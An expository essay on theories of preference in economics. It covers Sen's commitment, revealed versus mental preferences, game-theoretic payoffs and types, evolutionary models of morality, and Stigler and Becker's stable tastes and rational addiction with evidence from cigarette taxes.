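In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", Sen distinguished two reasons for helping other people. Suppose Ruth learns that the police are torturing prisoners. If she campaigns against it partly to relieve her own misery at the news, she acts from *sympathy*. If she would feel no worse for ignoring it but campaigns because torture is wrong, she acts from *commitment*. Someone who acts from commitment may knowingly choose what leaves her worse off, and an economist who reads her choices as a ranking of what is good for her will then get that ranking wrong.

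Hausman avoids this conclusion by defining a preference as a *total comparative evaluation*, a ranking that takes into account everything the person considers relevant, including moral principles. On this definition, Ruth prefers campaigning, so she acts against her interests but not against her preferences. The utility theorems are compatible with this definition because they place no limits on what people may care about. But economists who adopt it can't also assume that people are better off whenever they get what they choose. Sen's complaint was that economists wanted a single ranking to represent both a person's choices and their welfare.

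On this definition, as on the behaviourist view, Ruth can't knowingly choose an option she ranks lower. Beck concedes that this makes "she chose it because she preferred it" a shallow explanation of any single choice. A mentalist who wants to allow for choices against a person's own ranking needs a narrower notion of preference that leaves out some of what moves people to act.

### What people hide in public

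People may also act in public as though they wanted something they privately oppose. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*. In 1991 he used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe took almost everyone by surprise. Kuran assumes only that people care about the social and political penalties for an act as well as what the act supports, and that those penalties depend partly on what others do. Someone who hates the government may therefore attend its rallies, and someone who doesn't care about politics may join a protest because it seems dangerous to stay out.

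Kuran imagines a society of ten people. One would protest against the government even alone. The other nine would join only once 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100% of the population, respectively, were protesting, so at first only one person protests. Then one of the two people with a 20% threshold has a bad experience with an official, and her threshold drops to 10%. She joins, which brings in the other person at 20%, and each new protester brings in another until nine of the ten are protesting. Eight people have changed sides in public, though only one has come to dislike the government more.

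A behaviourist can say that the people who stayed home really did prefer staying home to protesting with almost nobody else. That is true, and it correctly describes what they chose. But it doesn't tell us what they thought of the government, which is what most observers wanted to know. Choices made in private, such as votes in a secret ballot, can give better evidence. Even then, no voter chooses who wins, so a preference between governments concerns outcomes that the person can't simply pick. (Players in a game also need preferences of this kind.)

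### Whether a pattern can explain anything

If a preference is just a pattern of choice, "Ruth chose Thai because she prefers it" seems to explain her choice by citing the choice itself. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that critics have assumed the wrong account of explanation. On a *unificationist* account, we explain something by showing that it fits a pattern with many other things. Thoma quotes the economist Ian Little, who defended this idea in 1949. Little wrote that a map of England explains the terrain, although the mapmaker used nothing but the terrain to draw it.

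This answers the charge of circularity, but leaves out some of what people want from an explanation. A description of the pattern in Ruth's choices doesn't show how they would change if someone intervened. Someone who wants her to eat differently needs to know what her choices depend on.

Other defenders say that one choice can cause another, and Beck uses a thought experiment to reject this. Suppose a woman would choose coffee over tea. If she were offered two coin tosses, one that might win her coffee and one that might win her tea, she would also choose the toss for coffee. Now suppose something forces her hand to the tea in the first choice and changes nothing else about her. She would presumably still pick the toss for coffee. So the first choice doesn't cause the second, and something in her causes both.

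Thoma doubts that the mental states that explain our choices are preferences of the kind decision theorists use. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her flatmate explains these choices by her broad desires for the taste of coffee and for calm. But a decision theorist needs a ranking of much more detailed options, such as tea before a meeting when there is plenty of milk. Thoma sees little evidence that people form attitudes to such detailed options before they choose.

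Beck answers that the preference can be the whole mechanism that produces coffee on most days and tea before meetings, whether or not the person choosing is aware of it. If we saw the person only on days without meetings, a utility function that always put coffee first would fit every choice we saw but misdescribe the mechanism. This is a good objection to anyone who identifies preferences with actual choices. It doesn't work against Thoma, who also counts hypothetical choices, because the person would choose tea before a meeting even if we never saw it happen.

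The two sides are closer than their names suggest once behaviourists include hypothetical choices. Guala defends a position between them. On this view, preferences are dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs and can have different causes in different choosers. A committee, for example, can have a preference because of how its members vote, even though it has no mind. Angner argues in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference. That seems right for estimating next week's coffee sales, since the estimate would be the same on any of these views.

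### What counts as a change of preference

The views do differ over whether a preference has changed. If preferences are patterns in actual choices, a new pattern is a new preference. But the pattern depends on how the economist describes the options. If Thoma's flatmate describes them only as "coffee" and "tea", he has to say that Thoma's preferences changed overnight, that she acted against them, or that she was indifferent. He can rule out indifference if she would have made the same choices even with a small inconvenience attached. Once he adds the meeting to the description, her preferences have not changed. The same might be true of the Chinese supermarket customers if the description of the vegetables includes freshness.

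For a mentalist, a person's choices may change even though their preferences haven't. If Tony starts going to Vesuvio because he learns that it is open, his beliefs have changed without any change in his taste in pizza. Most of Kuran's protesters started protesting because other people had.

Mentalists can also offer a reason to expect a preference to last. Economists routinely fit a utility function to some choices and use it to predict others, which works only if the pattern continues. Beck mentions but sets aside an argument by the economists Luigino Bruni and Robert Sugden that behaviourists can't justify assuming it will. A behaviourist can reply that the pattern has held so far, which is often good enough. But past choices alone don't show which new circumstances would break the pattern. Someone who knows that the guest leaves the last apple out of politeness has some idea of what she'll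 do when alone.

A preference can also change while the choices stay the same. In another of Guala's examples, neither Tony nor his neighbour Vince gives money for the Christmas fair. Vince hates fairs, while Tony would give if he thought others would, and is sorry that the fair won't happen. Beck argues that Tony's regret is evidence of what he wants, and that behaviourists struggle to explain why. If Tony came to hate fairs too, he would still give nothing. A behaviourist who takes hypothetical choices into account can agree that his preference would have changed, because he would no longer give even if he thought others would, but nobody could discover the change from his record of donations.

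## How game theory handles players' preferences

An economist who knows how Ruth ranks meals can predict what she will choose when she eats alone. When she is meeting her friend Omar, the outcome also depends on what he does, so both the economist and Ruth need to know his ranking too. Game theorists usually begin by writing down how each player ranks every combination of choices, and they assume that all the players know these rankings.

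### What goes into a payoff

Suppose an experimenter puts Ruth and Omar in separate rooms, where each must cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. She then pays them in dollars, with Ruth's amount listed first:

| | Omar cooperates | Omar defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ruth defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ruth cares only about her own money, she should defect. She gets $5 instead of $3 if Omar cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if he defects. Game theorists say that defecting *dominates* cooperating. Omar is in the same position, so both defect and get $1, although they could have had $3 each by cooperating. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Mutual defection is its only *Nash equilibrium*, which is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices.

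The table lists dollars, but a *payoff* in game theory is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, like the 0.7 for Ruth's pizza. It has to reflect everything the player cares about, such as keeping promises or the other player's welfare. It also already reflects the player's attitude to risk, so if Ruth dislikes risk, she has no reason to adjust for that again when she compares average payoffs.

Suppose Ruth values a dollar for Omar as much as a dollar for herself. Her payoffs are then 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. She does better by cooperating whatever Omar does, so she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the experimenter is offering the same money.

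Unselfish people can face the dilemma too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that people who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, may all achieve less than if they hadn't. Ruth might be playing for an animal shelter and Omar for a library. If each cares only about their own charity, both will defect, and each charity will get $1.

Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, describes Binmore's rule that nobody may introduce a new motive while analysing a game. *Modelling* a game means deciding what the players can do, what they know and what their payoffs are. *Analysing* it means working out what players with those payoffs will choose. If Ruth acts from what Sen called commitment, for example, the theorist should have included that in her payoffs at the start. The rule is sensible because it stops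 critics from changing the game halfway through. But it leaves all the difficult questions about what people want to the modelling stage, where game theorists usually just postulate the payoffs.

They also usually assume that the payoffs are *common knowledge*. This means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The assumption hardly matters in the prisoner's dilemma, because Ruth should defect whatever she thinks Omar wants. It matters in most other games. Suppose Ruth books a table for two, and Omar then decides whether to join her or stay home. The payoffs come from an abstract example of Lehtinen's, with Ruth's first again:

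| | Omar joins her | Omar stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth books pizza | 2, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Ruth books Thai | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

Ruth would most like to have Thai food with Omar. But Omar would rather stay home than eat Thai, so she should book pizza. To work this out, she has to know Omar's payoffs and expect him to act on them. In a longer game, where Omar had to plan for Ruth's later choices, he would also need to know her payoffs and what she believed about his.

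### What it means if someone cooperates

Binmore (2007), in *Game Theory*, derives the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma from choices that a person makes, or would make, outside the game. If Ruth would defect on learning that Omar has cooperated, the theorist gives her a higher payoff for defecting against a cooperator than for cooperating with one. If she would also defect on learning that Omar has defected, the theorist gives her a higher payoff for defecting in that case too. She would therefore defect whichever choice Omar made, so she doesn't need to know it.

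By this reasoning, someone who would cooperate with a cooperator "wouldn't be playing the Prisoner's Dilemma", and the theorist has written down the wrong payoffs for her. Some critics object that this makes the case for defecting true by definition. Binmore replies that nobody would dismiss 2 + 2 = 4 on those grounds. In a later essay, *Why all the fuss* (Binmore, 2015), he calls the analysis trivial and asks why so many scholars feel the need to deny it.

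Lehtinen agrees that a consistent player with these payoffs must defect, but adds that inconsistent people can be in a prisoner's dilemma too. If Ruth cooperates, she may have misread the table, or she may not reason the way the theory assumes. Her cooperation shows that the payoffs were wrong only if she is consistent, just as a failed GARP test shows that a shopper's tastes changed only if she made no mistakes.

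Experiments don't settle which explanation is right, because experimenters nearly always set the monetary rewards without measuring the players' payoffs. Binmore reports that inexperienced players cooperate slightly more than half the time, but that after about ten trials only around 10% still do. A theorist could explain the early cooperation by giving the players a concern for each other's earnings. But if that concern stayed the same, they should have kept cooperating. Binmore prefers to say that newcomers follow a social norm that suits repeated dealings, then learn that it doesn't suit this game. Lehtinen replies that an unconscious norm is just as psychological as a concern for others, so a behaviorist has no special reason to favor the norm explanation.

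Alternatively, the players may have wanted the same things throughout and made no mistakes. Ruth may want to cooperate with people who cooperate and to defect against people who don't. She would then start out cooperating and stop as she saw others defect. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to vary both what players expect of each other and how much experience they have. The psychologist Colman (2003) goes further and argues that people cooperate more than strict rationality permits, so the orthodox theory can't adequately explain how they interact.

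### Preferences over outcomes that never happen

Suppose Ruth and Omar play the dinner game every Friday. Ruth always books pizza because Omar would stay home if she booked Thai, and Omar always joins her. An observer never sees Omar refuse Thai food, because Ruth never books it. The observer might therefore wrongly conclude that Ruth prefers pizza to Thai food.

Lehtinen argues from cases like this that players' choices in a game can't define their payoffs in that game. A theorist needs payoffs for every outcome to show that one outcome is an equilibrium, but players in equilibrium keep producing the same outcome. Omar never chooses between pizza with Ruth and Thai food with Ruth, because she makes that choice for him.

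Hausman (2015) observes in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* that the prisoner's dilemma has the same problem. The payoffs imply that Ruth prefers Omar to cooperate, whatever she does herself. None of her choices in the game can reveal this preference, because she doesn't control what Omar does. Lehtinen also cites an example Hausman takes from *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy can choose whether to propose to Elizabeth, but not whether she accepts. He obviously prefers one answer to the other, and he needs that preference to decide whether to propose.

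Binmore can answer that the payoffs come from choices outside the game. This works for Omar's dinner, since someone could offer him an evening of pizza or an evening of Thai food with Ruth. It works less well for Darcy, who might refuse to press a button that made Elizabeth accept him, because he wants her to accept freely.

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the options may mean something different to a player when she chooses outside the game. Ruth may see defecting as protecting herself if she doesn't know what Omar has done, but as betraying him if she knows he has cooperated. An experimenter who measured her payoffs when she knew his choice could get the wrong numbers for the game, in which she doesn't know it.

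Lehtinen accepts that payoffs can describe what players would choose in hypothetical situations, but then the theorist is no longer relying only on what people can observe. It seems better to treat the payoffs as a hypothesis about what the players want. If the players do something unexpected, the hypothesis may be wrong, but the theorist's assumptions about how they reason may also be wrong.

### Players who don't know each other's payoffs

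People often have to deal with others whose preferences they don't know. Ruth's choice may then depend on what she thinks Omar wants, what she thinks he thinks she wants, and so on without end. In 1967–68 the economist John Harsanyi found a way to represent these unknown preferences and beliefs in an ordinary game.

Harsanyi gave each player a *type*, which covers everything the player knows privately, including their payoffs. At the start of the game, chance draws the types from a probability distribution called the *common prior*. Each player learns their own type but not the others', and the distribution is common knowledge. In a *Bayesian equilibrium*, each type of each player makes the choice that is best on average, given how likely the other players' types are and what each of those types does.

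Suppose Ruth has $2. She can keep it or send it to Omar, in which case the experimenter triples it to $6. If Omar is a *reciprocator*, he will return half, and Ruth will get $3. If he is selfish, he will return nothing. Ruth cares only about her own money and is neutral about risk. If p is the probability that Omar is a reciprocator, sending the money is worth $3p to her on average, and keeping it is worth $2. She should send it if 3p > 2, that is, if p > 2/3. Sending it is worth $2.25 if three quarters of people are reciprocators, but only $1.50 if half are.

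Players can share the common prior and still hold different beliefs once they know their own types. Suppose chance draws two reciprocators 40% of the time, two selfish players 40% of the time, and one of each the remaining 20%. A reciprocator should then think there is an 80% chance that the other player is a reciprocator, while a selfish player should think that chance is 20%. They disagree because their own types give them different evidence about the other player.

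The common prior rules out disagreement between people with the same evidence, so Ruth can't simply be more hopeful about strangers than Omar is. In a laboratory, the experimenter can justify the assumption by announcing the odds. People who have traded in the same market for years may have learned similar odds. But two strangers from different countries have no obvious reason to start from the same distribution, and a theorist who assumes they do is mostly making the mathematics easier.

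### What changes if types don't last

If Omar returns the $3, Ruth knows that he is a reciprocator, because a selfish player never returns anything. She should trust him next time, even if she started out thinking that few people were reciprocators. (This assumes that Omar didn't expect another round. Otherwise a selfish Omar might give up $3 now to get $6 later.)

Ruth's reasoning also assumes that Omar will still be a reciprocator next time. Suppose instead that each type switches to the other between rounds with probability q. After one return, the chance that Omar is still a reciprocator is 1 − q. Trusting him is worth 3(1 − q), which is more than 2 only if q is below 1/3. Trust is worth $2.40 if q is 0.2, but only $1.80 if q is 0.4. In the second case, Ruth should keep her money even though Omar has never let her down.

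Her evidence also goes out of date. If q is 0.2 and she hears nothing more from Omar, the probability that he is a reciprocator is 80% after one chance to switch, 68% after two and 60.8% after three. She still does better to trust him after two, when trusting is worth $2.04, but not after three, when it is worth about $1.82. In the long run the probability approaches 50%, and his earlier kindness no longer helps her predict whether he is a reciprocator.

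A theorist can bring back fixed types by defining them more broadly. Omar's type could be a sequence, such as "reciprocator in the first round, selfish in the second". Chance would draw the sequence at the start, and his type would not change afterwards. Ruth would then need to know the odds of every sequence, and seeing Omar return the money once would no longer reveal his type.

This is harder if Ruth affects what Omar wants, for example if being trusted makes him more trustworthy. The theorist could also include in his type a rule for how his wants respond to being trusted. But then only the rule is fixed, not Omar's preferences. So Harsanyi's approach doesn't require players to know each other's payoffs, but they still need to know how those payoffs might vary.

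### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

Orthodox theorists also assume that what people want doesn't depend on what they believe. In *Rational Decisions*, Binmore (2009) calls this *Aesop's principle*, after the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Under this principle, a person's preferences, beliefs and view of what is possible should be independent of one another. Binmore applies it to *intrinsic* preferences, which nothing relevant to the problem could change, such as a person's ranking of meals as opposed to her plans for the evening. He accepts that the theory leaves out some cases, such as people who choose to change their intrinsic preferences by taking up a habit.

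In 1989 John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced *psychological games*, in which payoffs can depend on the players' beliefs as well as their actions. Suppose Omar likes money but feels guilty about letting people down, and each dollar Ruth gets below what she expected bothers him as much as losing $2 himself.

Let b be Omar's estimate of how likely Ruth thought he was to return half the money. He then believes she expected 3b dollars on average. If he keeps all $6, guilt lowers his payoff by 2 × 3b, to 6 − 6b. If he returns half, his payoff is 3, so he returns it if b is above 1/2. Keeping everything is worth 6 to him if he thinks Ruth expected nothing back, but 0 if he thinks she was sure he would return half.

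An ordinary payoff table gives each player only one payoff for the outcome "Ruth sends the money and Omar keeps it". A theorist could split this into several outcomes according to what Ruth expected, much as economists distinguish taking an apple from taking the last apple. But what Ruth expects depends on what Omar will do, which is what the theorist is trying to work out. This is a difficulty for the rule that payoffs must be complete before the analysis begins.

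Omar's guilt can also make expectations come true, because he will return the money if both players expect him to and keep it if both expect that. He can sometimes infer what Ruth expects from her decision to trust him. If he knows that she cares only about money, he can infer that she thought the chance of a return was above 2/3, because otherwise she would have kept her $2. He will then feel too guilty to keep the money. The inference fails if he thinks she sent the money by mistake or out of charity.

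Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, uses the same approach to model people who help those who help them and hurt those who hurt them. He scores a player's kindness by comparing what they give the other player with the middle of a range of what they could have given. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating scores ½ and defecting scores −½. A player's total utility is

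money + (the other player's kindness) × (1 + own kindness)

If Ruth expects Omar to cooperate, she gets 3 + ½ × 1½ = 3.75 from cooperating and 5 + ½ × ½ = 5.25 from defecting, so she defects. If the experimenter cuts all the prizes to a tenth, she gets 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 from cooperating and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 from defecting, so she cooperates. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium whenever the prizes are at most a quarter of the original ones. Mutual defection is an equilibrium whatever the size of the prizes, because a player who expects unkindness wants to return it.

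Ruth follows the same rule in both experiments, but she cooperates for 30 cents and defects for $5. An economist who saw her play only for small change would expect too much cooperation when the stakes were higher. More generally, Rabin finds that the equilibria approach the ordinary Nash equilibria as the stakes rise. (In this particular game, an ordinary table with revised payoffs would give the same results, because cooperating is kind whatever Omar expects. In other games, whether an act is kind depends on what the person believed when they did it.)

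### Where the types come from

Assuming that two thirds of people are reciprocators doesn't explain why reciprocators exist. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed an explanation that both biologists and economists could use. In models of this kind, people act on their preferences, but the resulting money, food or other material gains determine which preferences spread. Individuals usually keep the same preferences for life, while the mix in the population changes because people with some preferences leave more descendants or are copied more often.

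Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, review the research that followed and find that much depends on whether people can see each other's preferences. In the trust game, if senders can recognize reciprocators, they will send money only to them. Reciprocators then keep $3 each time, while selfish receivers get nothing. Reciprocators therefore spread, even though each of them could have made more by keeping all $6. The survey cites a 1998 result by Güth and Hartmut Kliemt that trustworthiness can be *evolutionarily stable* if others can observe it, meaning that when nearly everyone is trustworthy, a few newcomers with other preferences do worse.

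If senders can't recognize reciprocators, they trust everyone as long as more than two thirds of receivers are reciprocators. Selfish receivers then make $6 while reciprocators make $3, so selfishness spreads until the share of reciprocators falls to two thirds, when senders no longer gain by trusting strangers. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied the general case in 2007 and found that when people meet at random and can't see each other's preferences, evolution leads to the same behaviour as if everyone cared only about their own material gains.

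By contrast, Alger and Weibull conclude in their survey that pure self-interest is unstable in virtually all games when everyone can see everyone else's preferences. Real people are presumably somewhere in between. They can tell something about each other's preferences, but a selfish receiver has a strong incentive to pretend to be a reciprocator, so it matters how hard reciprocity is to fake.

Evolution can also favor unselfish behaviour when preferences are hidden, provided that similar people tend to meet. In Alger and Weibull's *Homo Moralis* (2013), a person with the preferences that evolution favors chooses a strategy x to maximize

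u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

Here y is the other person's strategy, and π is the material payoff. π(x, y) is what the person gets, and π(x, x) is what they would get if the other person used the same strategy as them. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the person's *degree of morality*. Someone with κ = 0 is purely selfish, while someone with κ = 1 considers only what would be best if everyone did it, as in Kant's categorical imperative.

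Suppose Ruth has these preferences and expects Omar to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, with material payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If she cooperates, she gets 3(1 − κ) + 3κ = 3. If she defects, she gets 5(1 − κ) + 1κ = 5 − 4κ. Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4κ, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when κ is at least 1/2.

This assumes that each player must either cooperate or defect. If they can also randomize, κ has to reach 2/3 for both to always cooperate. Suppose Ruth defects with a small probability ε. Her expected gain is 2ε, because she gets 5 instead of 3 when she defects. If Omar did the same, she would also lose about 3ε from his defections, for a net loss of about ε. She will avoid defecting only if κ is at least 2(1 − κ). At κ = 1/2, each player cooperates two thirds of the time in equilibrium.

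To see why evolution would produce such preferences, suppose nearly everyone plays x and a few newcomers play y. Let σ be the probability that a newcomer meets another newcomer when newcomers are very rare. The newcomers' average material payoff is (1 − σ)π(y, x) + σπ(y, y), which is the formula above with σ in place of κ. If the existing population already chooses its strategy to maximize this payoff, no newcomer can do better by playing something else. Alger and Weibull prove that, under some technical conditions, the stable degree of morality is σ. σ is 0 if people meet at random and 1/2 if they interact only with their siblings.

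Binmore has little patience with Kant's reasoning. When his mother asked him to suppose that everybody behaved like that, he would tell himself that he wasn't everybody. That is a fair objection to the claim that reason requires people to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't apply to Alger and Weibull, who are describing what some people may want. If κ is 3/4, Ruth's payoffs are 3 when both cooperate, 2.25 when only she does, 2 when only Omar does, and 1 when neither does. She does better by cooperating whatever Omar does, so by Binmore's definition she isn't playing the prisoner's dilemma.

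## Explaining changed behaviour with unchanged tastes

Suppose Ruth listened to jazz for four hours a week last year and now listens for eight, although her income and the price of music haven't changed. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, advise economists to look for another explanation before accepting the obvious one, that her taste for jazz has grown. Their title is the Latin maxim that there is no arguing about tastes. They prefer to compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. The usual reading of the maxim is that a discussion has to stop once it reaches a difference in taste.

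They propose a research strategy of looking for differences in prices, incomes and skills, and they ask readers to judge it by how useful its results are. They don't claim to prove that tastes are stable. If an economist rules out taste as the explanation for Ruth's extra listening, they have to ask what made listening cheaper or more rewarding for her, whereas accepting that explanation would leave them nothing to investigate.

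### How skill changes the price of music

In Stigler and Becker's model, people get utility from *commodities*, such as health, prestige or the appreciation of music, rather than directly from what they buy. They produce these commodities by combining their purchases with their own time and skill. Ruth's skill at listening is a form of *consumption capital*, a stock she builds up through education and past listening.

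In a simple version, Ruth's appreciation M is her skill S multiplied by her hours of listening t. Suppose that M units of appreciation are worth 4√M to her, measured in hours of her time. She then chooses t to make 4√(S × t) − t as large as possible. If her skill is 1, the best choice is four hours. If a year of listening raises her skill to 2, the best choice is eight. Her utility function is the same in both years, but a unit of appreciation used to take her an hour of listening and now takes half an hour.

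This version leaves out Ruth's plans for the future. In the full model, the effective price of appreciation is the value of the time it takes minus the value of the time the extra skill will save later. If a unit takes time worth $20 and saves time worth $5, its price is $15. The saving shrinks as Ruth ages, because she has fewer years left to use the skill. Stigler and Becker use similar reasoning to explain why older people change their customs less than the young when the world changes. Older people have more skills suited to existing customs and less time to benefit from learning new ones, so their behaviour can differ even if their tastes don't.

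Greater skill always lowers the price of appreciation here, but whether it increases listening depends on the elasticity of Ruth's demand for appreciation. In the example the elasticity is 2, so a 1% fall in price raises the amount she wants by about 2%. If it were ½, she would want only a little more appreciation when her skill doubled, and she could get it in less time than before.

Stigler and Becker apply the same model to heroin, which people use to produce euphoria. Past use reduces the capacity for euphoria, so each unit requires more heroin and becomes more expensive. Here is what happens when Ruth's skill doubles and when a heroin user's capacity halves, if both start at four units a week:

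| | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Music appreciation | 4 → 16 | 4 → 5.7 |
| Hours of listening | 4 → 8 | 4 → 2.8 |
| Euphoria | 4 → 1 | 4 → 2.8 |
| Doses of heroin | 4 → 2 | 4 → 5.7 |

With an elasticity of ½, the user takes more heroin and gets less euphoria from it, which is roughly how people describe addiction. Stigler and Becker conclude that heroin is addictive because demand for euphoria is inelastic, though most people would reverse the cause and effect.

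They treat advertising as a change in price too. If an advertisement persuades Ruth that a $60 perfume will bring her three units of prestige instead of two, the price of prestige falls from $30 to $20 a unit, and she may buy the perfume without valuing prestige any more than before. The model works the same way if the advertisement is false, so it can still predict sales, but a purchase based on a false belief is poor evidence that Ruth got what she wanted.

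### Addiction as a long-term plan

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) developed the heroin example into a full theory. A smoker's utility depends on current smoking, other purchases, and the accumulated effects of past smoking, which wear off over time. A "rational" addict, in their sense, follows a consistent plan to maximize lifetime utility, and considers a cigarette's later harm as well as its price when deciding whether to smoke it.

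They call someone potentially addicted if smoking more now leads that person to smoke more later. In the simplest version of their model, this happens when

(σ + 2δ) × a > b

Here a is how much past smoking raises the value of one more cigarette, and b is how quickly the harm from each addition to the stock grows as the stock gets larger. σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, and δ is the rate at which the effects of past smoking wear off. Impatient people become addicted more easily because they give less weight to the growing harm.

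When the effect of past smoking is strong, there can be a threshold above which the habit grows and below which it fades. Suppose half the stock of past smoking wears off each year, and the smoker's best plan is to smoke 0.6 times the stock, minus 1. At a stock of 10, smoking adds 5 and 5 wears off, so the stock stays the same. At 12, smoking adds 6.2 and 6 wears off, so the habit grows. At 8, smoking adds 3.8 and 4 wears off, so the person smokes less each year and eventually quits. A temporary shock that moves someone from 8 to 12 can therefore start a lasting addiction without changing their utility function. Becker and Murphy suggest that this happened to some American soldiers in Vietnam, though most of those who used drugs there stopped after coming home.

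The theory differs from a theory of short-sighted habits in how it predicts people will react to future prices. A rational addict who knows that cigarettes will cost more next year expects to smoke less then. That makes building up the habit now less worthwhile, so he cuts down before the price rises, while a short-sighted smoker cuts down only afterwards.

### What smokers did when states announced a tax

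In 1994 Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy reported that Americans smoked less when prices were due to rise the following year. In *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, Gruber and Köszegi (2001) doubted this evidence. Only 8 of the 160 increases in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996 became law at least a year before they took effect, so most smokers could hardly have known about them that early. The earlier study also measured sales rather than smoking, and people may stock up before a price rise. When Gruber and Köszegi used taxes instead of prices and allowed each state its own trend, a higher tax next year went with more smoking this year, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

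They designed a better test using the months between the passage of a tax increase and the date it took effect. To measure smoking itself, they used birth certificates from 1989 to 1996, which record how much each mother smokes and cover roughly four million births a year. Mothers smoked less once a tax increase had become law, by about 1.8% for each 10% the increase would add to the price. Cigarette sales, however, went up. In California, which announced a 25-cent increase in November 1988, monthly sales rose from 6.68 packs per person to 8.71 in December, then fell to about 6 after the tax took effect.

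This is good evidence that at least some smokers look ahead, though women who have just given birth may have unusual reasons to think about quitting. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly than others.

Laboratory evidence on whether people can plan for their own habits is mixed. Experimenters can build a habit into the formula that determines participants' pay, so that the experimenters know which plan is best. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016) describes one such experiment in which people kept spending too much early on, even after extensive training, and another in which they came close to the best plan after a few simulated lifetimes.

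### The same forecast with a different policy

People can look ahead and still fail to stick to their plans. Gruber and Köszegi changed Becker and Murphy's model to describe smokers with present bias, who give extra weight to the present and so keep putting off quitting. Like those in the original model, these smokers cut down before a tax rise, because they expect to smoke less once it takes effect and this makes today's cigarette less worthwhile. Gruber and Köszegi's data were not precise enough to tell the two models apart.

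They do have other evidence for present bias. In one study, smokers who were trying to quit tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above their daily limit. People who expect to follow their own plans have no reason to punish themselves this way. Among high-school seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to quit within five years were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue. Gruber and Köszegi acknowledge that none of this proves that smokers are time-inconsistent. Someone might, for example, try to quit several times just to find out how hard it is.

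The two models lead to different taxes. If smokers are carrying out their own best plans, the government should tax only the harm they do to others. If they have present bias, a tax can also protect them from themselves. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that a pack of cigarettes costs the smoker $30.45 in lost years of life. They assume that people discount everything after the present month by an extra 10%, which suggests a tax of about $3 a pack. The best tax in their model is somewhat lower, because smokers who know they have this bias already limit their smoking a little. The exact amount depends on how strong the habit is and how fast it wears off, but they conclude that the tax should be at least $1 higher than the rational addiction model implies.

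Critics of rational addiction have long complained that the theory describes addicts as content, when many are miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because of a divorce or a death, and would be even unhappier if someone stopped them. In a later reply, reported by Jacobs, Becker says that addicts may have taken a reasonable gamble and lost. These replies can explain why addicts are unhappy, but not why someone would tear up money to make their own smoking more expensive.

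### Whether any behaviour could count against stable tastes

Ruth's utility from listening is 4√(S × t), or 4√S × √t. An economist who did not use the concept of "appreciation" could say that Ruth gets 4√t from t hours of music when her skill is 1, and about 5.7√t when it is 2. This economist would conclude that her taste for listening has grown by 41%, whereas Stigler and Becker would say that her taste is constant and her skill has doubled. The two descriptions imply the same choices at every price, so we could not tell from any record of her listening which is right.

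Jacobs quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that a change in the ability of music to produce relaxation may be just as arbitrary as a change in the taste for music. The economist Joel Sobel adds that the modeller is free to choose the commodities, the amount of capital and the way that capital works. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg makes a related point in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (1985), where he calls Becker's theory a rearrangement of the conventional one. If nobody can observe the stock, an economist can move almost any change of taste into it. (Designers of AI systems can do much the same by counting a user's preferences among the facts about the world that a model tracks.)

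The history of the theory supports this objection. Stigler and Becker expected a tax on a harmful addictive good to have relatively little effect on how much addicts used. Becker and Murphy concluded that, over the long run, price changes tend to have larger effects on more addictive goods. Both papers assume stable tastes, so neither result could have refuted that assumption. Evidence that smokers ignore the future could not have refuted it either, because Becker and Murphy allow people to discount the future at any rate. They accept that even complete short-sightedness formally fits their definition of rational behaviour, though they ask whether it should be called rational.

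When people pass up an apparently profitable opportunity, Becker (1976), in *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior*, postulates a cost that outsiders may not see. He admits that this completes the theory in an "almost tautological" way, and compares it to how physicists preserve the conservation of energy by postulating uses of energy that they can't always observe. He argues that the completed theory should be judged by whether it is useful. Assuming stable preferences at least stops economists from inventing a change of taste whenever a prediction fails. He and Robert Michael had argued in 1973 that, without a good theory of how preferences form, economists could explain anything by saying that tastes had changed.

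That reply is strong against someone who says only that tastes changed, but weaker against economists who specify how they change. In models of *habit formation*, for example, what a person wants now depends on a weighted sum of their past purchases, and the economist has to say how quickly the weights decline. Jacobs cites a 1981 proof by Frans Spinnewyn that Stigler and Becker's approach is mathematically equivalent to a model in which people foresee their own habits. So a theory of changing tastes can be as testable as a theory of changing skills, as long as it limits what can change and why.

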